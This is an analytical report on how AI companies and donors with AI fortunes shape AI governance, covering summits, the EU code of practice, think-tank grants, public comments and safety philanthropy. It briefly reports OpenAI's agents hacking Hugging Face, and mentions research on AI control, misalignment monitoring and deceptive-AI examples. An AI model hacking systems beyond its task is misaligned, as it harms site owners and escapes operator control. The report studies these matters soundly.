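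France widened the agenda for the Paris summit. Its themes included public services and the future of work, and more than 800 people joined preparatory groups, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit*. Asians in Tech's *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* records that one working group on governance brought together 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups. The summit's final statement called for open, ethical and safe AI. It also warned against market concentration, a warning the largest companies had no obvious reason to want. Business Standard (2025) reported that 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union signed the statement, but the United States and Britain refused.

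The New Delhi summit was the first that didn't require an invitation, but government and industry ran most of it. *India’s ‘AI Impact Summit’ Promises Little More Than Spectacle* (Gupta, 2026) cites an analysis of 793 public events, in which government bodies helped organise about 40% and multinational companies and industry associations another 35%. Some of the industry organisations were also sponsors. Organisations that run a session have more influence than those that attend, because they can choose the subject and the speakers. Company leaders also had access to heads of state through a CEO Roundtable, while civil society had no forum with similar access.

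Gupta, who founded an Indian digital rights group, wrote that words such as "innovation" and "growth" appeared throughout the programme of the India AI Impact Summit, while "discrimination" and "surveillance" were mostly missing from the titles of the main sessions. The article was written before the summit opened, so it describes the plans and not what people said there. Afterwards, Amnesty International complained that the summit had produced no concrete commitments to stop harmful practices such as biometric surveillance, according to JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026).

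Companies were heavily involved in all four summits, but the emphasis moved from catastrophic risks to economic opportunity. Differences between the host governments explain this shift better than a fixed company preference for catastrophic risks would. Companies could still have influenced each host, or found something useful in each agenda, such as voluntary safety commitments in Seoul and new business in New Delhi. The guest lists don't show which of these happened. Birhane and colleagues instead analysed news coverage around the summits.

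### The EU code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a better case for studying influence on conclusions, because the public can compare its drafts. The code, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to the AI Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, and nearly 1,000 participants took part.

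Developers of these models also had separate workshops with the experts. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, complained in 2025 that this gave companies much better access than civil society, which relied mainly on written comments and large online meetings. The Commission had announced the workshops in advance, so the difference in access isn't in doubt. The Commission's defenders could reasonably answer that the experts needed to know whether developers could carry out the measures.

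The first draft of the code, from November 2024, included large-scale discrimination among the "systemic risks" that developers of the most powerful models would have to assess. The third draft, from March 2025, moved it to a list of additional risks for possible consideration. The final code names four risks that these developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, including threats to fundamental rights.

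Here a present harm clearly lost priority to mostly catastrophic ones during a process in which companies had privileged access, but this doesn't prove that companies caused the change. The AI Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much simpler software can also discriminate. Other parts of the Act deal with AI in hiring and credit. The experts could have moved discrimination for those legal reasons alone. Full minutes of the workshops would help settle the question, especially if they showed who first proposed the change.

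### Company money for think tanks

Companies can also fund the organisations that governments invite to these meetings. In September 2023, in the same week as the first Senate forum, Google launched its Digital Futures Project with a $20 million fund for think tanks and universities. The project's subjects included AI's effects on security, jobs and governance. The first ten recipients included the Brookings Institution, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the Center for a New American Security, SeedAI and the education fund of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights.

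People from all five of these organisations, or from the Leadership Conference itself, were guests at the Senate forums. A count by sector would list most of them as civil society and would not show Google's funding. The funding probably didn't get them invited, since Google announced the grants only two days before the forums began. More likely, Google and the senators both chose them because they were already prominent.

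Google's money also didn't guarantee support for the industry. Maya Wiley, who leads the Leadership Conference, said the senators' focus on innovation and industry overshadowed real-world harms. Brookings published the article in which Alanoca and Okolo accuse the AI summits of corporate capture. These examples count against the idea that Google bought its grantees' opinions, but they don't show whether the grants changed which subjects the think tanks worked on. Testing that would require comparing their publications before and after 2023 with those of similar think tanks that Google didn't fund.

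### Public comments on AI rules

The strongest evidence against industry dominance comes from written consultations, in which US agencies invite public comments on proposed rules or request information before they have a specific rule in mind. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,664 comments on 40 such consultations about AI, known as dockets, from ten federal agencies.

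They tested for "information capture", in which companies gain control over regulators by supplying more technical information than anyone else can match. They used a language model to extract the sources cited in each comment, then compared types of commenter, controlling for comment length. The table converts their main results into the expected number of citations in a comment of typical length.

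| Commenter | Expected citations |
|---|---|
| University | 9.6 |
| Civil society organisation | 9.3 |
| Government body | 8.6 |
| Trade association or coalition | 6.7 |
| Business | 4.0 |
| Individual | 2.5 |

Businesses relied mostly on websites. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did, and civil society organisations more than three times as many. Businesses did not stand out for citing their own work either. Of the 38 commenters who accounted for 55% of self-citations, only ten were businesses. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that comments alone let industry capture regulators through information.

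That is a real problem for anyone who assumes that companies dominate every channel. The method does, however, leave room for some kinds of advantage:

- Comparing comments of equal length removes the effect of writing more. In the study's model, doubling a comment's length multiplies its citations by about 2.4, so a business could match a university by writing twice as much.
- Trade associations usually represent companies, but the study counts them separately. They cited legal sources about three times as often as businesses did, and companies may leave the detailed legal arguments to them.
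- A company can describe its own unpublished tests without citing anything. This may be the information that regulators find hardest to get elsewhere, and a count of citations would miss it.
- The study classifies commenters by type and not by who funds them. Some of the civil society groups may have had company money, like the nonprofits in Bertrand and colleagues' study of corporate donations.

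Tran and colleagues also excluded comments shorter than two pages, which removed 10,452 of the 13,698 they had collected. At least 8,327 of those came from individuals. The results therefore describe organised, detailed submissions better than public participation as a whole.

The study didn't measure whether the comments changed anything, since many of the dockets haven't led to rules. Tran and colleagues cite earlier research on other subjects, by Susan Webb Yackee and others, which found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. But they also cite a study of 854 rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Tran and colleagues didn't sort comments by the risk discussed, so their results can't show whether companies prioritised catastrophic risks or present harms.

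### Open dockets and invited roundtables

Seats and time at a roundtable are limited, so inviting an executive leaves less room for others, and the host decides whom to invite. An open docket has no such limit, and a civil rights group can still comment however many companies already have. The fourth Senate forum gave 16 guests two hours, an average of seven and a half minutes each if the senators didn't speak. Some guests felt rushed, and several told Miller that the head of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, got a notable amount of the time. One guest wanted to say more about discrimination in banking but didn't get another chance to speak.

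A speaker's reputation matters more in a closed meeting than in written comments, because listeners can't easily check a claim as they hear it. In a written comment, a researcher with no public profile can cite 30 studies, and an opponent can check them and file a reply. Tran and colleagues suggest that business comments often rely on assertion or on the commenter's own authority. That approach is weak in a document that rivals can read, but it may work well for a famous chief executive talking to senators. Many forum guests also submitted written statements, which the senators published, but outsiders still can't tell which spoken arguments persuaded anyone.

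Companies may put less evidence into their comments because they have other ways to reach officials, such as lobbying, hearings and private meetings. A civil rights group with one policy analyst and no regular access to senators has more reason to put all its evidence in the docket. If so, thin comments from businesses would be a sign that they have influence through other channels. Researchers could test this by checking whether the companies that meet officials most often submit the least written evidence.

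Openness also protects less against agenda-setting than against one-sided evidence, because the agency still chooses the question. If it asks how to speed up the use of AI in hospitals, commenters can send hundreds of well-sourced answers without getting it to consider discrimination in hiring.

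## Fortunes made in AI companies as a source of AI safety funding

A few very rich donors supply much of the money that AI safety nonprofits use to pay the people who write their comments on proposed AI rules. Some of these donors own shares in the companies that their grantees assess. Most of the money comes from personal fortunes made in AI companies, so no company chooses who receives it, but the donors' wealth still depends on how well the companies do.

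### From shares to grantees

In May 2021 Anthropic raised $124 million from a group of investors led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Dustin Moskovitz was one of them. Money from Moskovitz's shares can reach a safety researcher in four steps:

1. Moskovitz, already rich from Facebook, bought the shares in 2021.
2. In early 2025 Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved them, at an estimated value of $500 million, into what Forbes called a nonprofit vehicle. Tuna said this would "dispel any perception of conflict of interest".
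3. Coefficient Giving looks for promising grants and recommends them to Good Ventures, the couple's foundation. Good Ventures has no staff, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, and Tuna chairs both organisations.
4. Good Ventures or a donor-advised fund pays the grantee.

Moving the shares meant the couple could no longer profit from them personally, but it tied their charitable budget to Anthropic's value. They have no stake in OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, so its success would not add to that budget.

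The stake is now worth far more than $500 million. In September 2026 Bass (2026), a critic of AI safety groups, claimed on X that Good Ventures held over $7.7 billion in Anthropic stock, most of its portfolio. The figure is unconfirmed but plausible. *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) reports that investors valued Anthropic at $60 billion in January 2025. They valued it at $1.5 trillion when it listed in November 2026. A $500 million stake would have grown 25-fold to $12.5 billion, less any shares sold and dilution from new shares.

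Suppose a foundation has $10 billion in assets besides its Anthropic shares and spends 10% of its total assets each year. With $500 million in Anthropic shares, it would spend $1.05 billion. With $12.5 billion in shares, it would spend $2.25 billion, and if the share price then halved, its budget would fall by $625 million. Grantees would be affected by the cut even if the foundation had never sold a share to pay them.

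### One funder's share of the field

Published totals for Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants conflict. The newsletter article *Who Funds the Watchdogs* gives $336 million since 2017, then uses the same figure for Coefficient's giving to all causes since 2011. Both totals are far too low. Coefficient's own *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that it committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

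The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a guide for grant seekers, counted about $400 million for 2025 from Coefficient's public list of grants. This total includes a fund for catastrophic risks in general, which may explain why it is higher. The bulletin also estimated what other funders give to AI safety.

| Funder | 2025 | Share | 2026 (expected) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400m | 72% | $1,000m | 56% |
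| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | 11% | $350m | 20% |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0% | $250m | 14% |
| Macroscopic | $30m | 5% | $100m | 6% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (Tallinn) | $35m | 6% | $30m | 2% |
| Six smaller funders | $29m | 5% | $50m | 3% |

The shares are calculated from the bulletin's figures, several of which are guesses. The list counts some money twice and leaves out governments and AI companies. Coefficient's own estimate of the field suggests its share is much smaller. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) put climate philanthropy at $9 billion to $15 billion a year, about 20 times what philanthropists gave to AI safety and security in 2024. That implies a field of $450 million to $750 million, of which Coefficient's $168 million would have been 22% to 37%. Coefficient is clearly the largest funder, but whether it supplies a third of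 the money or two-thirds depends on which other funders are included.

There are also fewer independent donors than funders. Lightcone Commons, one of the six smaller funders, started in 2026 with money from Tallinn and Moskovitz, among others. A group that replaced a Coefficient grant with one from Lightcone Commons might still depend on the same fortune.

In a 2025 post, Coefficient conceded that it and Good Ventures supplied "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and asked other donors to correct the two organizations' blind spots. For example, Coefficient had been slow to act on the view that advances in AI were making technical safety research more valuable. Coefficient also said that Good Ventures passes over some excellent opportunities, and that some conservative AI policy groups might not suit it.

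According to the post, Coefficient can usually offer outside donors grants that are two to five times as cost-effective as the last ones Good Ventures funds. The post was meant to attract donors, so the figure may be optimistic. But if it is roughly right, some very good work is going unfunded because of one couple's preferences. Donors can set the agenda in this way without any wish to protect Anthropic.

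Coefficient also increasingly decides which organisations exist. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post by its staff, explains that they closed a call for proposals so they would have more time to work out what the field lacks and recruit people to provide it. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it, which makes grants faster but gives more weight to a few people's judgement.

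This income can be uneven. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling AI systems that might resist their operators, had revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. Nonprofits often record a multi-year grant in the year they win it, so the drop doesn't prove that a donor withdrew. Coefficient gave Redwood $36 million in November 2025, and Coefficient's staff have since recommended more than $70 million over two years.

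### The Anthropic pledge and the OpenAI Foundation

Giving from AI fortunes could become much larger than Coefficient's. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, a pledge worth $112 billion at the company's listing price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). The pledge was worth an estimated $37.8 billion in February. The founders haven't named recipients. If they gave away a tenth of the $112 billion each year and spent a tenth of that on AI safety, the field would get $1.1 billion a year, about what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026.

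Employees will give as well. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that Anthropic matched some early employees' donations three to one, and that the company says about half its staff take part in donation matching.

Anthropic's new Public Benefit Fund uses company money and is separate from the founders' pledge. In October 2026 the company committed 5% of its shares to the fund, subject to stockholders' approval. Those shares would be worth $75 billion at the listing price. The board can add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. The fund may do little for AI safety, since Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says that safety research will mostly stay inside the company. Its example of a use for the money is helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts.

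The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, owns 26% of OpenAI and can appoint its board, so the usual distinction between a company and its donors hardly applies. News reports value the stake at about $130 billion, which implies a company worth $500 billion. A 26% stake would be worth $325 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI is now seeking.

The foundation plans to give $1 billion to all causes in 2026. The bulletin's guess that a quarter of this will go to AI safety is very uncertain, because the foundation had announced only $130 million in grants across all causes when the bulletin was written. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs the foundation's programme on AI resilience, which covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. Like OpenAI's own grants, the programme covers both catastrophic risks and present harms.

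More than 60 organisations have joined Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition pressing for the OpenAI Foundation's assets to serve the public, according to Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 billion OpenAI Foundation has other nonprofits on edge*. Coefficient is at least a separate organisation from Anthropic, whereas an OpenAI founder oversees the OpenAI Foundation's grants for research on the risks of products like OpenAI's own.

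### The $40 billion projection

Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, said in September 2026 that AI fortunes could soon produce about $40 billion a year in new giving. The interview, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), shows that this figure is a $37 billion projection, rounded up. The projection comes from Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who estimated in May that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in charitable assets and assumed that donors would spend 10% of it a year. If they spent 5%, the total would be $18.5 billion a year. The $40 billion covers every cause, including global health and animal welfare, so only part of it would go to AI safety.

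Anthropic began trading publicly on 19 November, but many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had ruled out a 2026 listing by mid-September, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). The company now expects to list in the first half of 2027. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), it has lowered its target valuation, previously at least $1.4 trillion, after investors showed less interest than it had hoped.

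OpenAI's foundation can make grants before the company lists, which limits the effect of the delay in listing. Anthropic's rise may matter more. The founders' pledge, Anthropic's fund and the OpenAI stake, valued at $130 billion, add up to $317 billion, not counting any gifts from employees. All three are share values, so a fall in AI stocks would shrink them at the same time.

### Holden Karnofsky

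Holden Karnofsky has had close ties to the largest funder and to two of the companies its grantees assess. He co-founded Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient, which made a grant to OpenAI in 2017, and he sat on OpenAI's board from that year until 2021. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and was once a roommate of her brother Dario, Anthropic's chief executive. In January 2025 he joined Anthropic, where he works on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks from its models.

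*Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that Karnofsky's job at Anthropic had influenced Coefficient's grants. His ties matter more because Coefficient and Anthropic share people and ideas. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Karnofsky led work on the February 2026 version of the policy, which recommends that AI companies have independent bodies review their safety claims. Those bodies must have no financial interest in Anthropic, yet Karnofsky also wrote that its employees "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might do such reviews.

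A nonprofit that receives cash from employees owns no Anthropic shares, so it might comply with the rule as written. But if it expected more gifts from the same people next year, it would still have a reason to care about the share price.

### Two opposite complaints

Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI. She accused Coefficient of refusing to fund the group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Karnofsky's published views give her some support. He has argued for helping companies to do more "risk-reducing things that don't slow them down", whereas a pause is meant to slow them down. Transformer predicted that groups such as PauseAI would get little of the new Anthropic wealth.

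But Coefficient turns down many groups that don't threaten AI companies. The founder of Coordinal Research, which built tools for safety researchers, described the field as having "effectively one big funder" after Coefficient rejected a request for $1 million. Coefficient may also think that campaigning for a pause is a poor use of money, regardless of who would gain or lose from one. It says it will keep turning down good proposals so that it can concentrate on its most important bets.

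Tallinn does not fit Elmore's theory well. He led Anthropic's 2021 funding round and, as *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports, attends its board meetings as an observer. Yet his stated funding priorities include speed limits on AI development, liability laws, committees with a veto, and off-switches. An investor can evidently want to restrict the industry he invested in. But his fund is only about 2% of the bulletin's total for 2026, so he cannot make up for a larger funder's refusal.

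Opponents of regulation make almost the opposite complaint. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) describes a loop in which safety groups produce alarming findings, donors subsidise journalists to report them, and the resulting fear gives the groups more power. Bass adds that Anthropic's rising value funds more of this alarm, and says METR is in effect "on Anthropic's payroll".

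Donors who hold Anthropic shares can afford to fund more warnings about AI if those shares gain value. But METR takes no money from AI companies, so the charge that it is on their payroll is wrong. Cari Tuna says she and Dustin Moskovitz began funding AI safety in 2015, six years before he invested in Anthropic, which counts against the idea that the shares created their concern. Alarm about AI also invites regulation, which could lower Anthropic's share price.

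Berger denied that Coefficient favours one company, saying, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." He argued that philanthropy builds expertise before governments are ready to regulate, and that companies shouldn't be left to regulate themselves. His best example is Redwood, which OpenAI brought in to help analyse the incident after OpenAI's agents hacked the developer site Hugging Face in July 2026. METR told Transformer that it had declined donations to protect its "actual and perceived impartiality".

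Both complaints can be partly true. A donor could fund many warnings about catastrophic risks and also prefer remedies that let companies go on building, much as the sugar industry paid to fight tooth decay without cutting sugar. Coefficient openly puts worst-case risks first in its AI work, so there is little doubt that its money helps the side that favors those risks in the wider dispute over priorities. It is much harder to tell whether the donors' Anthropic shares influence which remedies they fund.

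### Critics of Anthropic and who funds them

If money linked to Anthropic discourages criticism of the company, the groups that depend most on that money should criticise it least harshly. Three organisations criticised Anthropic sharply, but their funding differs, so some are better tests of this claim than others.

METR is the weakest test of this funding's influence because it has moved to other donors. Its predecessor received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022, but METR's donors now include the Pew Charitable Trusts, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. In its October 2026 *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Material missing from the public version led METR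 to think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume.

METR avoids Anthropic-linked money, so either side of the funding debate would expect it to be free to criticise Anthropic. Its review is therefore better evidence on whether dependence on access mutes criticism than on whether funding does. The review also counts against the charge that evaluators manufacture alarm. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the current risk low, though mainly because its models still had limited capabilities.

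SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' safety practices, is more directly tied to Anthropic's investors, since Tallinn is its main funder. An Anthropic researcher also sits on its advisory board and comments on its methods. SaferAI has still cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 and then to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, the source for these details, reports three downgrades but gives scores for only two.

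The lower scores show that Tallinn's money didn't stop SaferAI from marking Anthropic down, but Anthropic still ranks first among the 12 companies rated. It may deserve that rank, or the raters may give it the benefit of the doubt in close cases. SaferAI could check by having outsiders apply its 65 criteria to anonymized descriptions of each company's practices. If Anthropic fell to third, the raters' familiarity with the company might have helped its original score.

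The strongest evidence against the claim that this funding mutes criticism of AI companies comes from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's listing, CAIS organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. TNW's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) noted that they ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development. CAIS counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

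Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient, supplied nearly half of CAIS's operating revenue in 2022 and 2023, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. If CAIS still depended on Coefficient in 2026, it was attacking a company whose value supports its funder's budget, when the attack could do the most damage. If the grants had already ended, CAIS had less to lose and the statement is much weaker evidence. Judging this case requires knowing the date and size of CAIS's last grant, and whether Coefficient funds it again.

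These cases show that donors with Anthropic shares don't silence everyone they pay. They don't show how often grantees soften a report, because these grantees drew attention by being critical. A fairer sample would include every group that Coefficient and Tallinn fund, and would compare what each published about Anthropic with what it published about OpenAI and Google. Transformer belongs in that sample too, since Coefficient is its main funder. Transformer still printed Elmore's accusation, and disclosed the funding in the same article.

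### Work that never got funded

Even a complete set of published criticism would miss groups that never got started. Suppose eight people want to found groups to test Anthropic's models, and four want to found groups to campaign for a legal limit on how powerful those models can be. Donors fund six of the testers and none of the campaigners, and all six funded groups later publish harsh reviews of Anthropic's safety work. Someone who reads everything they wrote will conclude that the money had no effect on criticism, because the four campaigns never started and so published nothing.

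The published reviews might even make the missing work harder to notice. A field full of sharp arguments about whether Anthropic tests its models properly looks independent, even if hardly anyone is in a position to argue that Anthropic shouldn't build the next model at all. The CAIS statement is especially informative because it attacked the company's basic strategy as well as its methods.

Rejected applications would reveal some of the missing work, as they would for company grants, but less of it, because Coefficient finds most of its grants through its own research. A founder who was never approached, or who expected to be rejected and didn't apply, wouldn't appear in any file. Researchers would have to survey people who considered starting an organisation and ask what they would have worked on, who they approached and why they gave up.

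Researchers could also look for an effect by studying sudden changes in donors' wealth. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, which removed about $32 million a year in AI safety grants for reasons unrelated to the grantees' work. Researchers could check which subjects shrank afterwards and which found new donors. In spring 2027, many Anthropic employees will be able to give away most of their shares for the first time. If researchers record now which groups call for binding limits on AI companies, they can see whether those groups grow more slowly than the rest once the new donations arrive. They would also need to record which groups refuse the money, since refusing it would also slow a group's growth.

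## Which risks gain attention: text analysis, interviews and survey experiments

People who think industry money distorts AI priorities have at least three different distortions in mind, and each implies something that researchers can check.

According to the diversion account, the money draws attention to catastrophic risks and therefore away from present harms. Critics of the Horizon fellowship quoted by Politico held a version of this view. If they are right, companies and their grantees would talk about catastrophe more than other people do, and audiences who hear about it would care less about discrimination or fraud.

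According to the deregulation account, industry money promotes the view that regulation is the danger. If so, companies would likely resist strict rules regardless of which risk the rules address, and would usually argue about innovation, red tape and rival countries.

If the pre-release account is right, industry funding promotes technical work that developers do before they release a model, such as training it to refuse harmful requests. Research on harms that arise once people use the model, such as cyberattacks or bad medical advice, should then be scarce.

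The diversion and deregulation accounts can overlap. A company might study catastrophic risks before release and then argue that its tests make a law unnecessary. But the accounts sometimes lead to opposite predictions, as with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that aimed to prevent catastrophic harms. It would have required documentation and reviews from the largest AI companies for only a narrow class of advanced models. Companies that wanted lawmakers to concentrate on catastrophe had reason to welcome the bill, but AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* reports that large parts of the industry fought it. This opposition fits the deregulation account better than the diversion account, unless companies want lawmakers to talk about catastrophe without passing a law.

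### Warnings of catastrophe and public concern

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks down the argument that talk of existential risk (the risk that AI could wipe out humanity) diverts attention from current harms, and questions each causal step. For example, critics claim that such talk increases hype and investment, which then distract people from those harms. The paper suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and faster development then made people worry. It also finds that companies' recent communications show strong concern about immediate harms that affect their brands. It accepts that executives could distract from present harms by resisting regulation and calling for self-regulation, but they could do that without mentioning extinction.

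*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments in which 10,800 people in the United States and Britain saw different portrayals of AI's risks. Warnings about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about current harms. Participants consistently gave priority to current threats such as bias, misinformation and job losses.

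This is strong evidence against the idea that members of the public have a fixed amount of worry, so that fearing extinction more means worrying about discrimination less. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a commentary by a writer who takes existential risk seriously, concluded that the claim that one worry distracts from another "simply is not true". That conclusion goes too far because, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the result doesn't show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

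An experiment could mimic a legislature's limited time by asking participants to divide ten congressional hearings among AI risks. People who had read about extinction might rate fraud as worrying as before, but give it two hearings instead of five. The hearings would then show a large distraction effect that was absent from the ratings. Legislative staff would be better participants, since they help set real agendas.

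Extinction also seems to be a poor subject for holding the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about nearer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. They argue that campaigns centred on existential risk have not produced sustained public action. They were looking for messages that mobilise the public, not for evidence about companies' motives, but their findings imply that fear of extinction would be a weak message for a company trying to distract voters.

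The diversion account also assumes that attention has moved away from the risks that deserve it, but experts disagree about which risks those are. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who each picked the three risks out of 24 that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks were chosen most often, by 26.8% of experts, followed by concentration of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). If everyone had chosen at random, each risk would have been picked by 12.5% on average, so even the top risk was picked only about twice as often as chance would predict. A funder could reasonably cite this list to support prioritizing either catastrophic risks or present harms.

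### What companies and universities publish

The most detailed comparison of research topics comes from Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With help from a language model, they identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sorted them by topic. For most of the analysis, they credited each institution in proportion to its share of a paper's authors.

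Companies devoted a larger share of their papers to safety or reliability than universities did, about one in six compared with one in eight. But company work increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release. Research on ethics and bias was far more prominent at universities, and Strauss and colleagues think companies now pay more attention to the existential risks of a model acting on its own. That part of the study supports the diversion account, at least for the companies' own research.

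Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words related to areas where deployed AI could do serious harm, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers matched. The researchers conclude that companies "severely neglect" the risks of deployment. The table converts their counts into rates to show where the gap comes from.

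| Subject | University papers per 1,000 | Company papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 10 | 6 |
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 8 | 16 |
| Effects on behaviour, such as persuasion and flattery | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 4 | 3 |
| Disclosure, audits and standards | 4 | 5 |
| Copyright | 1 | 1 |

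Companies wrote about misinformation at roughly a third of the universities' rate, but about accuracy at twice the universities' rate. Customers notice when a chatbot invents facts, so research on accuracy makes the product easier to sell. Without the accuracy papers, the overall gap would widen to about 3% for companies against 5% for universities. The rates for the last four subjects hardly differ, though each company figure is based on seven papers or fewer.

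The rates measure interest in a subject better than interest in its harms. The 4% and 6% are shares of all generative AI papers, not just safety papers, and Strauss and colleagues classed only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the finance papers as safety research. A paper on using a model to summarise company accounts could count towards the total even if it never mentioned a risk.

Even taken at face value, the figures show that companies and universities both neglect what happens after AI systems are released. Strauss and colleagues had language models sort the papers on testing, and only about 15% to 35% dealt substantively with the period after release. The share seems to have been similar for companies and universities. Only four papers in the database covered how companies moderate and filter content. None covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, which is consistent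 with *Brainrot*'s complaint that research overlooks addiction.

Universities find it hard to study how people use models because they can't see the logs of what users ask and what models answer. Companies can see the logs, but publishing an analysis of them could give evidence to someone suing the company. Strauss and colleagues also cite a philosophy of existential risk that treats the model itself as the source of danger and so directs research towards the model instead of its users. Their data cover the topics researchers chose but not their reasons, so the relative influence of lawsuits, profit and philosophy remains a matter of judgement.

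Companies may also study harms after release without publishing the results. Strauss and colleagues acknowledge that companies revise their models in response to users' experience. They found that published research declined between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which may be holding papers back for competitive reasons. If so, a company's papers could reflect its research less accurately as its products reach more people.

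The universities are also an imperfect comparison group, because the six include MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, where Abdalla and Abdalla found that company grants were common. The comparison may therefore make companies' choice of topics look less unusual than it is.

In an earlier study, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) examined which kinds of catastrophic-risk research companies prefer. They sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They included only work on developing AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse, and left out research on systems already in use. The study therefore can't show whether the companies neglected discrimination or harm after release.

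Within that scope, 31 papers (39%) were about improving the human feedback used in training, and 19 (24%) were about interpretability, which means working out what happens inside a model. One paper was about building small examples of deceptive AI to test safeguards. None were about risks from AI systems interacting with each other or about controlling a model that its developer doesn't trust.

Delaney and colleagues attribute part of this pattern to companies' incentives. Training on human feedback began as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots more helpful, so companies would have had reason to develop it even if they didn't care about catastrophe. The researchers expected three approaches to remain neglected without outside funding: studying small examples of deceptive AI, making interacting systems safe, and designing systems that are safe from the start.

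Their counts are now mainly of historical interest and may have been incomplete. Arthur Conmy, commenting on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a post about the study, said the data missed about half of DeepMind's interpretability papers from the period. Even if all 19 papers in that category had been DeepMind's, adding another 19 would raise the category's share from 24% to 38%. That would at most swap the top two topics, and it wouldn't add papers to the topics with the fewest.

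Both studies suggest that companies favour research that improves their products. This explains the many papers on accuracy, a present problem, and on human feedback, a line of work that began with worries about advanced AI. A simple preference for research on catastrophic risks would explain only the human feedback papers.

### Regulation as the danger

News coverage gives a better view of companies' public arguments. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, read 100 news articles for signs that industry was gaining control over its own regulation. They counted 249 instances, which they sorted into 27 mechanisms such as lobbying, private meetings with officials and funding research.

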